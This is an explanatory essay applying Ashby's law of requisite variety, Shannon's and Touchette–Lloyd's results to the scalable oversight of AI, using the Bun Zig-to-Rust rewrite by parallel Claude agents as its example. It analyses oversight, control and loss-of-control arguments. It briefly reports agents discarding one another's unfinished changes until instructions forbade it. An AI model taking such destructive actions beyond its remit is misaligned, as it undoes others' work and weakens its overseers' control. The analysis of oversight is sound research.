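# What AI alignment can learn from requisite variety and second-order cybernetics

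## What is scalable oversight, and what did cybernetics study?

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems whose work people could not judge unaided. Cybernetics, which dates from the 1940s, studied control and communication in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) proved the law of requisite variety, which states that under certain conditions a regulator can steady a system only as far as its own range of responses allows. People often cite this law to argue that humans cannot oversee an AI more complex than themselves.

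### A million lines in eleven days

The practical problem is clearest in software. Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, has about 22 million downloads a month. It was written in the programming language Zig until spring 2026. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. According to Bun (2026), he gave much of the translation work to a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

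Gergely describes the rewrite in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Sumner first spent about three hours talking with Claude about how to carry Zig's patterns over into Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a 600-line guide. After a trial on three files, 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel through all 1,448 files. Separate Claude sessions, instructed to find fault, reviewed each change twice. The rewrite took eleven days. Sumner merged the result on 14 May. It changed 2,188 files and rewrote a million lines, according to heise's *AI Porting*.

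Someone who had to approve that change by reading it would need about 35 working days for a single pass, at one line a second for eight hours a day, and that is too fast for a proper review. Gergely describes different checks: a compiler that reported some 16,000 errors for the agents to fix, a large suite of tests, the Claude reviewers, and Sumner's own confirmation that the finished program worked. The method produced good results. The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* reported that the new version, initially a test release, fixed 128 bugs. But Gergely adds a condition that few projects meet, which is that the test suite must be so thorough that passing it means the software works.

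Few code changes are that large, but the trend is general. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Bodkin et al. expect the volume of AI work to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything an expert could not understand.

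### Training on human judgements

Weak judgement does more harm in training than in code review, because developers use human judgements to shape the AI itself. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs or pick the better of two. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, and adjust the first model until its outputs score highly. RLHF requires people to recognise a good answer, but not to specify what makes it good.

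RLHF depends on people's capacity to evaluate what the model wrote, and sometimes they can't. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a fundamental limit on the method. If two programs look equally clean but one leaks passwords under rare conditions, a rater who cannot find the leak will prefer each program about half the time. The ratings then carry no information about the leak, and training gives the model no reason to avoid it.

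A bias that raters share is worse than ignorance. If raters like confident explanations and the leaky program happens to come with the more confident one, training favours the leak, even without any deliberate deception by the model. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because a larger sample averages out only random mistakes.

A judge can also fail for lack of time. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes agents that work faster than a person can review from agents that work outside the reviewer's expertise. Bun is mainly an example of the first problem, because Sumner knew the codebase well enough to follow any one file, but there were more than a thousand files. The leaking program is an example of the second, and an extra week might not help the rater.

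### What scalable oversight proposes

Both kinds of failure appear in the changing definitions of scalable oversight. Bodkin and colleagues trace the term to a 2016 paper by Amodei and others, which asked how to use limited human oversight effectively in training. By 2022 Bowman and others were defining it as the supervision of systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, the OpenAI researcher Trębacz says that people's ability to verify code has to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* comes closest to Ashby's concerns, defining scalable oversight as techniques that may let less capable systems oversee and control more capable ones. On that understanding, an overseer can be a person, a group or another AI, so long as it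 judges and corrects the AI in question.

Researchers have made four main proposals:

- In iterated amplification, people split a hard task into parts that they can manage with the current AI's help, then train the next AI on the combined answers.
- In recursive reward modelling, people train AI assistants on their own judgements and use those assistants to help them judge AIs that do harder work.
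- In weak-to-strong training, developers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers, in the hope that the strong one will outdo its teacher instead of copying the teacher's mistakes.
- In debate, AIs argue for and against a claim, and a human judges the arguments rather than the underlying task.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) groups iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling together because both break a hard evaluation into simpler ones that people can supervise and then recombine. How well any of the four methods works is an empirical question, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses such a protocol in production. Trębacz, however, describes an AI reviewer that OpenAI runs on every internal code change, and calls that scalable oversight in practice. The two accounts are compatible if "scalable oversight"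 covers any AI help with checking, which is looser than the meaning intended in the proposals.

The *Singapore Consensus* warns that if scalable oversight methods work, developers could also use them to build capabilities beyond what people can reliably monitor.

### Cybernetics, 1948 to 1974

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field after the Greek word for steersman in his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, and defined it as the science of control and communication in the animal and the machine. Ashby's textbook followed in 1956. He directed research at Barnwood House, a psychiatric hospital in Gloucester, and wanted to know what principles must hold when a doctor tries to restore normal function to a patient, a system of enormous complexity. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, applied the ideas to business in *Cybernetics and Management* (1959) and *Brain of the Firm*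 (1972), treating the company as the complex system and its managers as the regulator. In 1974 Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, gave the name "cybernetics of cybernetics" to the study of systems that include their own observer. This field is now better known as second-order cybernetics.

Two habits of thought from Ashby's book matter for AI. The first is to study how things behave, regardless of what they are made of, so a valve, a nerve and a committee can all count as regulators if they do the same job. The second is to ask what behaviours a machine could produce before asking why it produced a particular one. Older biologists asked why an egg cell grows at all, for example, while Ashby took growth for granted and asked why a rabbit's egg becomes a rabbit and not a dog or a fish. An overseer who has to approve an AI system before anyone uses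 it must ask much the same question about what it could do, because a record of what the system has done so far covers only a small part of that.

### The parts of a regulated system

Ashby's simplest example is a thermostat-controlled water bath. The *essential variables* (E) are the quantities that matter, here just the water temperature. The *acceptable set* (η, or eta) contains the values of E that people can tolerate, say 36 to 37°C. A *disturbance* (D) is anything that would push the temperature out of that range if nothing counteracted it, such as a cold draught, a splash of cold water, or a cold flask lowered into the bath. The *regulator* (R), here the thermostat and its heater, responds to disturbances to keep E within η.

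The last part is what Ashby calls the table (T), which is everything the regulator has to take as given, such as how fast this much water loses heat. At each step of regulation, a disturbance occurs, the regulator responds, and the table determines which outcome follows from the two. That outcome lies either inside η or outside it. In this basic scheme, R detects the disturbance directly. A real thermostat usually detects it only when the water has begun to cool, so a little of the disturbance gets through before the heater responds.

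Ashby allows E to have any number of components, each with its own condition. This is useful for AI, where people want code that runs, keeps data safe and does what they asked for.

Ashby illustrates good regulation with a buyer who tests two temperature-controlled baths for a day against similar disturbances and compares their temperature records. One record shows every draught. The other is nearly flat, and that bath is the better one because its record gives almost no information about the disturbances. A good regulator blocks the flow of variety from the disturbances (D) to the outcome (E), here the bath's temperature. *Variety* is Ashby's word for the number of distinguishable states in a set, or the logarithm of that number, in bits.

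The blocking can be passive or active. A tortoise's shell stops blows wherever they come from, whereas a fencer without armour has to watch each thrust and answer it. AI developers use both kinds of defence. Denying an agent an internet connection is a passive defence, because the agent then cannot send data out, whatever it tries. Having a reviewer read each proposed action before it takes effect is an active defence, and it requires the reviewer to respond quickly.

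### Where the AI goes in the diagram

Ashby defined D, R and T by what they do, and he warned that the boundaries first drawn between them may need revision. With AI, there are at least three reasonable ways to draw these boundaries, and the Bun rewrite contains an example of each.

| Part | AI as source of disturbance | AI as the system steered | AI as regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance (D) | Faulty code from the agents | A workspace that many agents share | Memory errors and awkward old code |
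| Regulator (R) | Tests, compiler and reviewers | Sumner, who rewrites the instructions | The agents |
| Table (T) | The program that takes in the code | The agents | The codebase and the Rust language |
| Essential variables (E) | Crashes and bugs in the merged program | How much of each agent's work survives | Behaviour of the finished program |
| Acceptable set (η) | Few enough for users to tolerate | No agent undoes another's work | Same behaviour as before, fewer crashes |

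The middle column comes from an incident that Gergely recounts. About two minutes into the main run, agents began to issue commands that set aside or discarded one another's unfinished changes. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid those commands, rather than correcting the files one by one, and the work resumed. The agents were the machinery he was steering, as a driver steers a car.

An AI treated as the table is still unpredictable. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so T has an input that the diagram leaves out. Ashby handles a noisy table by counting its noise as part of D, but he notes that this does not remove the noise, so the regulator has more disturbance to deal with. A table can also help by blocking part of the disturbance before the regulator acts, as a model that reliably refuses dangerous requests would.

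If the AI is the regulator (R) in Ashby's diagram, people can take the role of the controller (C), who chooses the target that R must pursue. In the rewrite, Sumner was the controller, and he used a 600-line guide and a test suite to state what he wanted. Ashby shows that if R is a perfect regulator, C has complete control of the outcome, whatever the disturbances do.

The choice of essential variables is open too. Many writers on loss of control take E to be the AI's own behaviour and ask whether people can keep it within bounds. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from what people want. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires, among other things, enough variety to deal with disturbances. On this account, people can be in control of their food supply without directly controlling every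 AI involved in it. They can also lose that control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control. People's goals seem the better choice of E for a society as a whole. A company about to release a model still has to ask whether people can keep the model's behaviour within bounds, because that behaviour is the part the company can change.

If complexity means variety, whether a less complex overseer can regulate a more complex AI depends on the AI's role. If the AI is the source of disturbance, every harmful thing it might do adds to the variety the overseer must counter, and the pessimistic argument from Ashby's law looks strong. If the AI is the system being steered, much depends on how many of its possible behaviours would lead to unacceptable outcomes. If the AI is the regulator, its variety helps the overseer, since a simple overseer can set a target for a complicated machine.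 This last arrangement requires the regulator (R) to obey the controller (C), a condition that Ashby included in his diagram and did not have to defend for a thermostat.

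## What does the law of requisite variety prove?

The law comes from a game for two players, D (the disturbance) and R (the regulator), who sit in front of a table that both can see. D moves first and picks a row. R sees which row it is and picks a column, and the letter where the two meet is the outcome. R wins if that letter is the target. Ashby starts with a table on which R can always win:

| D's move | α | β | γ |
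|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

If the target is *a*, R answers row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. R could also force *b* or *c*, because every letter appears in every row, but forcing any one letter takes all three columns. If R chose β every time, the outcome would be *a*, *c* or *b* depending on the row, so D would decide it. In the water bath, the rows would be draughts and cold flasks, the columns would be heater settings, and the letters would be temperatures.

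### Nine disturbances, three responses

Ashby's main example is harder for R, with nine rows and still only three columns (reordered to make the letter *k* easy to follow):

| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | f | f |
| 2 | f | k | e |
| 3 | a | m | k |
| 4 | b | b | b |
| 5 | c | c | q |
| 6 | m | h | h |
| 7 | d | j | d |
| 8 | j | a | p |
| 9 | h | l | n |

The simple form of the law assumes that no letter occurs twice in the same column, which is true of this table. So if R never changed its move, every disturbance would have a different effect. Ashby set aside tables with repeats because they make the game too easy by sometimes letting R keep the same move when D changes.

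Suppose D eventually plays all nine rows, and R must settle on one reply to each. R ignores the target for now and tries only to keep the number of different outcomes small. In row 1, R can get *k* from column α. Column α contains no other *k*, so R has to switch to column β to get *k* in row 2, and to column γ to get it in row 3. Each column has now supplied its only *k*, so R must accept a new letter in row 4. That letter can also cover at most three rows, so R needs another by row 7. Nine rows in groups of at most three give at least three outcomes. By the same reasoning, a table with r rows and c columns leaves at least r/c outcomes if no column repeats an outcome.

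The proof is a counting argument. Two disturbances can end in the same outcome only if R answers them differently, so if R has three answers, at most three disturbances can end in any one outcome.

With variety measured in bits, the division becomes a subtraction:

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

Here V(O), V(D) and V(R) are the varieties, in bits, of the outcomes, the disturbances and R's moves. Ashby summarized the law as "only variety can destroy variety". Nine disturbances have 3.17 bits of variety and three moves have 1.58, so the outcomes must have at least 1.58 bits, which is three outcomes. Doubling the number of R's moves would lower this minimum by one bit.

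R can't get down to three outcomes on this table, because rows 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9 have no letters in common and so produce five different outcomes. The best R can do overall is *k*, *b*, *c*, *j* and *h*. The law therefore gives a necessary condition for regulation, not a sufficient one, and a regulator with plenty of responses may still fail. In row 4, for example, the outcome is *b* whatever R does. If *b* is fatal, R needs a different kind of response, and adding a hundred more columns with *b* in row 4 wouldn't help.

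### When outcomes repeat

Many real tables do have repeats. A large tub of water hardly registers a draught that would chill a cup, so several draughts may leave it at the same temperature without any help from the heater. Ashby gives an example with five rows and four columns (again in a different order):

| D's move | α | β | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d | b | a |
| 2 | a | d | a | d |
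| 3 | a | a | d | a |
| 4 | a | b | d | b |
| 5 | b | a | d | d |

If the target is *a*, R can play α for any of the first four rows without knowing which one occurred, and needs β only for row 5. Two responses therefore reduce five disturbances to one outcome. The simple formula gives a minimum of 5/2, which rounds up to three outcomes.

In section 11/9 of his book, Ashby extends the law to such tables by letting each outcome occur k times in a column. One outcome can then absorb k disturbances for each of R's moves, and the formula becomes:

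V(O) ≥ V(D) − log k − V(R)

The new term, log k, is the variety that the table removes by itself, which later writers call buffering. A tortoise's shell, for example, has a very large k.

A press photographer, another of Ashby's examples, shows how the terms fit together. Twenty subjects differ in distance and in the exposure they need, and the photographer wants every negative to come out alike. Twenty subjects make 4.32 bits, so the camera must have at least 4.32 bits of settings, which is twenty. Now suppose that the film is more forgiving, so that one setting can give the same result for as many as four subjects. Buffering then removes 2 bits, and the minimum falls to 2.32 bits, or five settings. Suppose also that the picture editor will accept either of two densities. The acceptable set η now contains two outcomes, or 1 bit, and R has to bring the outcomes down only to that:

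V(R) ≥ V(D) − log k − V(η) = 4.32 − 2 − 1 = 1.32 bits

That is 2.5 settings, so three in practice. The subjects are as varied as before, and the camera has become simpler.

People often quote the law without the buffering term. In *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Joslyn point out that the popular version, in which a regulator must have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, is not true in general. Their counterexample is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet normally manages to find food and avoid poisons. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which proposes cybernetics as a foundation for AI agents, repeats the mistake when it states that a regulator with a smaller state space than its environment cannot neutralise all disturbances. Ashby's five-row table is a counterexample to that claim too.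 How well someone can oversee an AI depends heavily on how many of the AI's possible actions a single response can deal with.

### A theorem about tables

Ashby writes that the law "owes nothing to experiment". It states that certain arrangements of letters in a rectangular table are impossible, and he compares it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot. No new circuit or material could overturn it. Experiments can only show which table describes a given situation.

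Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the idea "a limited tautology" and argues that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of contrary cases and may miss options when they design a controller. Calling the law a tautology is hardly an objection, since Ashby said much the same and a result that follows from logic alone can still be useful. The complaint about how people use the law is fair. Cases like the bacterium don't refute the theorem, because they don't meet its condition on repeats. But an engineer who forgets that condition might give a heater more settings when it would be cheaper to insulate the tank.

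Applying the law requires facts, which can be wrong. Ashby disputes the common remark that Hitler's control over Germany was total, arguing that, as regulation, it amounted to only one man-power. He admits that this claim still had to be tested. The figure depends on counting Hitler alone as the regulator. Counting the police and party officials as part of the regulator would give a much larger figure, and the theorem doesn't determine which count is right.

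### The same law for entropy

Counting gives every disturbance the same weight, however rare it is. Ashby therefore proves the law again for *entropy*, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If the disturbances occur with probabilities p, their entropy is H(D) = −Σ p log p. Eight equally likely disturbances have an entropy of 3 bits. If one of the eight almost always occurs, the entropy is close to zero.

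The proof also uses conditional entropy. H(D|R) is the uncertainty that remains about the disturbance once R's move is known. The condition that no column repeats a letter becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), where E is the outcome. This means that once R's move is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The rest of the proof derives the law from this inequality by algebra.

1. The joint uncertainty of D and R can be split in two ways, so H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).
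2. By the condition, H(E|R) is at least as large as H(D|R). Putting it in the other's place gives H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R).
3. The right-hand side is now the joint uncertainty of R and E, which can never exceed H(R) + H(E).
4. It follows that H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E), and rearranging gives H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

The term H(R|D) measures how uncertain R's response remains once the disturbance is known. If R always responds to a given disturbance in the same way, the term is zero and the minimum is H(D) − H(R), which matches the result from counting. Buffering lowers the minimum further, by a constant K.

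The quantity H(R) − H(R|D) has a name of its own, the *mutual information* between D and R, or I(D;R). It measures how much R's moves reveal about the disturbance. The law can therefore be written more compactly:

H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R)

The formula explains why a regulator that presses buttons at random achieves nothing, even with a thousand buttons. It also covers regulators with poor information. In the game, R sees D's move perfectly, which is the best possible case. A driver behind a rain-covered windscreen can turn the wheel as usual but can't match the turns to the road. A thermostat that detects a draught only when the water cools has a related handicap.

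Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic variety, what it can do, from its effective variety, what it will do, and they take the law to be about effective variety. The entropy version of the law supports this reading, because H(R) depends on how often R makes each move, and a move that R never makes adds nothing to it. Likewise, an off switch that nobody would ever press adds no variety to the oversight of an AI.

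Entropy has its own drawback because it is an average. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance on a given day adds only about 0.00002 bits to that day's uncertainty, so a regulator could ignore it and still look nearly perfect. The counting version gives that disaster a whole row, like any other disturbance, so counting is the safer guide where a single failure would be intolerable.

### The regulator as a communication channel

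Ashby found the law before he saw its connection with communication theory, as he recalls in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958, reprinted 1991). The connection is with Theorem 10 of Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding work of information theory. Shannon imagines a noisy line and an observer who sees both what the sender transmits and what arrives. The observer sends corrections to the receiver over a second channel. The theorem gives the capacity this second channel needs, which equals the uncertainty the receiver still has about the original message.

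In Shannon's example, the line carries 1,000 binary digits a second and noise flips one in a hundred. Correcting those ten errors a second takes about 81 bits a second, rather than ten, because the observer has to tell the receiver which digits are wrong.

Ashby treats Shannon's noise as the disturbance, the correction channel as the regulator, and the message as a constant, such as a temperature to be kept steady. In the form that matches Shannon's theorem, the law is that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel.

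Only half of Shannon's theorem has the same structure as Ashby's law, although Krippendorff's dictionary entry on Principia Cybernetica Web, *Tenth Theorem of Information Theory*, calls the theorem an isomorph of the law. Shannon proved that too small a correction channel must leave errors, which matches the law. He also proved that a large enough channel can remove all but a tiny fraction of them, and the law has no counterpart to this result. Shannon's receiver can change any digit identified as wrong, but a regulator can only choose among the columns of its table, and sometimes every column contains a *b*.

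One of the exercises in Ashby's book applies the channel version to a general. The opposing army has ten divisions, and each can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, which makes 10 million bits in all. The general's intelligence comes from ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter:

10 × 60 × 480 × 2 = 576,000 bits a day

That is less than 6% of what complete regulation would require. Even with perfect intelligence, the general can dictate orders at only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day, or 360,000 bits in total. The orders are therefore the narrower channel, so hiring more signallers would not help. At least 9.64 million bits a day of enemy manoeuvre would go unanswered.

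Generals can still win battles because most of those 10 million bits concern details, such as which lorry goes first, that don't affect who wins. In the law's terms, the table contains many repeats, and the general can accept many outcomes. The calculation rules out only *complete* regulation, in which nothing the enemy did would have any effect.

### What a bit of feedback is worth

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, working at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proved a more general limit in 2000. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare two kinds of controller. An open-loop controller acts without looking at the system, like a hand brake. A closed-loop controller measures the system first and chooses its action accordingly. Their theorem limits how much the measurement can help:

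ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

ΔH is the reduction in the system's entropy, X is its initial state, and C is the controller's state. Each bit of information the controller gains about the system lets it remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than the best blind action could.

Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, proves the bound by considering what a controller can do after it has taken its reading. It applies one action to all the states that fit the reading, so it can remove no more of the remaining uncertainty, H(X|C), than a blind controller could. The final uncertainty is therefore at least H(X|C) − ΔH(open) for someone who has seen the reading, and no smaller for someone who hasn't. Subtracting this bound from the initial uncertainty, H(X), gives a total reduction of at most H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH(open), where H(X) −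 H(X|C) is the mutual information. The longer paper adds that ΔH(open) has to be the largest reduction a blind action could achieve from any starting distribution, because a reading may leave a distribution on which some action works unusually well.

Their simplest example is a system with two equally likely states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. A controller without a sensor can't reduce the uncertainty, because flipping an unknown bit gives another unknown bit. A controller with a perfect sensor gets one bit of information, which removes one bit of uncertainty: it flips the state only when it is 1, so the system always ends at 0. A sensor that is wrong 11% of the time supplies only about half a bit, so the system ends at 0 in 89% of cases and about half a bit of uncertainty remains.

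Both of these actions are one-to-one, which is equivalent to Ashby's condition on columns, and ΔH(open) is zero. If X plays the role of D, the bound is then exactly H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R), so Ashby's algebra of 1956 already contained this case. Touchette and Lloyd extend the result to actions that are not one-to-one. Some actions merge several states into one, as buffering does, and make ΔH(open) positive. In a chaotic system ΔH(open) can be negative, because every available action drives neighbouring states further apart. If each step adds at least one bit of uncertainty, the controller has to gather at least one bit per step to keep the uncertainty from growing.

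Researchers have since extended the result. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports similar limits for controllers that act repeatedly. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg broadened the analysis from entropy to a wider class of cost functions. This helps because low entropy is a poor definition of success. Touchette and Lloyd note that limiting entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient. If someone wired their flipping controller backwards, the system would always end at 1, so its entropy would be zero but the result would be wrong.

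Nothing in the mathematics makes 0 right and 1 wrong. Ashby assumes throughout his book that outside considerations have already fixed the goal. For example, a cat has to keep dry and a fish has to keep wet. He writes that before anyone can discuss regulation, "we must know what is important and what is wanted".

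## Does the law rule out a simple overseer for a complex AI?

The pessimistic argument from Ashby's law has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A regulator needs at least as much variety as the system it regulates.
2. A more capable AI has more variety than the people who oversee it.
3. Therefore those people cannot regulate the AI.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Ashby proved something different from the first premise, and people who use the argument tend to assume the second.

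### Who argues this way

Yampolskiy (2020) draws the most sweeping conclusion. In *On Controllability of AI*, he argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, citing Ashby's law among many impossibility results from other fields. He sets a demanding standard, asking for complete certainty of safety and control in the worst case, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) that keeps improving itself. He accepts that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses, and that an AI with some capability given up could still be very useful and carry limited risk.

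Yampolskiy's argument from variety differs from the three-step one because it treats the AI as the regulator. He argues that a superintelligence would face an almost endless range of situations and need an equally wide range of responses to handle them safely, so nobody could limit its outputs without taking away variety it needs. Ashby's table with five rows and four columns is a counterexample. Two of R's four columns are enough to get *a* in every row, so R can still get *a* every time if the other two are forbidden. Likewise, a taxi driver who may not drive on pavements can still reach every address. A limit on outputs weakens regulation only if it removes a response that some disturbance requires. That does happen, and Chin and colleagues describe a common trade-off in which the rules that keep a subordinate's goals in line also reduce what the subordinate can do, but this is far from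 showing that an AI's outputs can't be limited safely.

A post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, comes closer to the three-step argument. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a flat with four rooms, with a remote control whose single button sends it to the living room. The owner exchanges the remote for one with two buttons, then one with three, and knows without testing the third remote that it won't cover all four rooms, because each button can send the cleaner to only one room. The author concedes in a footnote that sequences of presses, up to some maximum length, could signal more rooms. The author then argues that as AI systems grow more complex, people will have to think much faster or give up control, but labels this part of the post speculative.

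*The Queen's Dilemma*, another LessWrong post, mentions in passing that the law suggests fundamental limits to human control over more capable systems. A commenter asked how that follows from Ashby's game, guessing that the human is the regulator, the AI is the source of disturbance, and capability means having more moves. The author replied by describing a world full of advanced AIs whose effects people must counter through a large enough correction channel, and conceded that this might seem a bit alien to the idea of control. The exchange did not settle how capability relates to variety.

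Some recent applications of the law are narrower. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses it to argue against relying on a single audit to oversee a fleet of AI agents, because the agents keep producing new behaviour after the audit. The paper presents this as an application of the law, not a proof. Chin and colleagues give the equivalent example of a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year. Both points are sound, and neither depends on the AI being more complex than the auditor.

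### Size, complexity and variety

In chapter 13 of his book, Ashby discussed very large systems, with examples much like the overseer's problem, such as an economist trying to prevent a slump or a psychotherapist treating a brain as large as the therapist's own. He argued that what usually makes regulation hard is the variety of the disturbances, and that size matters only so far as it adds to that variety (13/2). It often does, because each part may start in an unknown state and may also let in influences from outside. But a larger system can also bring fewer disturbances than a smaller one, as when a library with a million books is easier to keep in order than a room with twenty toddlers.

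*The CASE Framework* (2026), which applies the law to companies' AI agents, accordingly compares the regulator with the disturbances it must absorb. Gershenson's *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) goes further and supports something close to the pessimist's first premise. Its "law of requisite complexity" requires an efficient active controller to be at least as complex as the system it controls. Gershenson derives this law by treating variety as a synonym for complexity, following a suggestion in Bar-Yam's work on complex systems.

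A system can have high variety but low complexity under Gershenson's own definitions. He defines complexity as the product of emergence, which is greatest when a system is least predictable, and self-organisation, which is greatest when it is most regular. The product is lowest at either extreme. A series of fair coin tosses is completely unpredictable, so it has the most variety a series of heads and tails can have, and the least complexity. A regulator that had to respond differently to heads and tails would need one bit of variety per toss but hardly any complexity.

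Gershenson's practical example is a set of self-organising traffic lights. They came close to the theoretical optimum at every traffic density, though they fell furthest short at the densities where they were less complex than the traffic. The example suggests that complexity helps, but it doesn't support a strict limit.

Ashby defined complexity as the amount of information needed to describe a system, according to *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008). A mechanical watch has many parts and takes a long description, but in ordinary use its owner only has to correct it when it runs fast or slow. A large language model contains billions of numbers, but their quantity is a poor guide to how many different problems the model will cause. *What is a Systems Approach?* also notes that Ashby's law depends heavily on how disturbances are counted, and that real applications are valid only if the count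 is right.

Counting responses also leaves out their scale. *Special Operations Forces* (2016), which applies the law to military units, points out that good control in a complex environment depends on the scale of responses as well as their variety. An editor may have a thousand ways to reword a sentence but no way to stop the presses, whereas one switch that cuts the power acts on everything at once.

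### Less variety than it seems

Ashby sees three options when a regulator looks too small for its task: accepting worse outcomes, enlarging the regulator, or finding that the disturbances have less variety than they seemed to (13/4). He gives most of his attention to the last. A *constraint*, in his sense, is a regularity that makes the real variety of a set smaller than it first appears. Discovering one may turn "regulation impossible" into "regulation possible" (13/5), and he calls this "the would-be regulator's only hope" when nobody can enlarge the regulator.

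Suppose a reviewer suspects the same mistake in 20 files. If each file could be right or wrong independently, there are 2²⁰ possible patterns (about a million), or 20 bits. If the agents all copied from the same line in a shared guide, the files are either all right or all wrong, which is 1 bit, and correcting that line removes the cause of the mistake. Sumner's change to the instructions during the Bun rewrite worked for a similar reason, since many copies of Claude were following them.

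Ashby examines the constraint of repetition at length. His water bath faces three disturbances: a draught, sunshine and a cold object. If 400 of these arrive over a year in any order, there are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, or 634 bits of variety, and the year's responses need as much. But a machine with three rules, one for each disturbance, can deal with any of those sequences. There are only 27 ways to assign one of three responses to each disturbance, so choosing the right machine takes less than 5 bits.

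Copies of one AI model probably share many faults, so they should repeat much the same errors. Researchers would need experiments to learn how many distinct faults there are and whether new ones keep appearing.

A developer can also impose a constraint rather than discover one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends measures such as bounded permissions, which keep an AI's important actions within limits that people can assess. People then don't have to review every action or understand every computation. For example, if an agent can write to only one folder, they don't need a separate plan for damage to each of the others.

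### One response for a million states

The LessWrong post defines requisite variety in a way that allows an exact test of the first premise. A set of responses *controls* a set of disturbances if, for each disturbance, it contains at least one response that leads to an acceptable outcome. The *requisite variety* of the disturbances is the size of the smallest set of responses that controls them, which is four for the vacuum cleaner.

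Suppose an AI can get into a million harmful states, and its overseer has a switch that stops it. If a stopped AI is acceptable whatever state it was in, the single response "halt" controls all million states, so their requisite variety is one response, or 0 bits. Ashby's extended formula gives the same result. A million states have about 20 bits of variety, but buffering removes all 20 because every state leads to the same outcome in the "halt" column.

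An AI that is always off is useless. If people also want harmless work to go ahead, the overseer needs two responses, "continue" and "halt". Two is still far fewer than a million, so a regulator does not always need as much variety as the system it regulates.

### A thousand modes and one bit

The data-rate theorem, a result from engineering, leads to a similar conclusion about systems nobody can simply switch off. It concerns linear systems, whose behaviour is a combination of patterns called *modes*. In the simplest case, each mode grows or shrinks by a fixed factor at every step. When someone balances a broomstick on their palm, vibrations in the stick (stable modes) die away on their own, but any tilt (an unstable mode) grows.

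For a system without noise, *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the smallest channel capacity, C, that can stabilise it:

C = Σ log₂ |λ|, summed over the unstable modes

Here λ is the factor by which a mode grows at each step. Stable modes add nothing to the sum, so if one of a system's 1,000 modes doubles at each step and the other 999 shrink, the system needs a channel of only about 1 bit per step. If all 1,000 doubled, it would need about 1,000 bits per step.

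*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) gives the minimum for noisy systems whose channel carries one of a fixed number of messages at each step. The number of messages must be at least *a* rounded down, plus one, where *a* is the product of the unstable growth factors. A single mode that grows 1.9-fold therefore needs two messages, or 1 bit. A mode that exactly doubles needs three, although 1 bit on average is enough if the number of messages can vary from step to step.

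The method is easy to follow when the noise has a limit. Suppose the controller knows that the tilt lies between −C and C (C now being a range, not a capacity). The tilt grows by a factor *a* at each step, and random pushes add at most B. The sensor sends one bit, which tells the controller whether the tilt is to the left or the right. This halves the range of possible tilts, and the controller pushes back by aC/2 to centre what remains. The new limit is:

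C(next) = (a/2) × C + B

With a = 1.9 and B = 1, the limit settles at 20, whatever its starting value. With a = 2, the bit only cancels the growth and each random push widens the range further, so exact doubling needs a third message.

If the noise has no limit, a rare large push can throw the tilt outside the expected range. Kostina and colleagues therefore have the sensor occasionally send a bit to report whether this has happened. If it has, the controller stops pushing and tests wider and wider ranges until it finds the tilt again.

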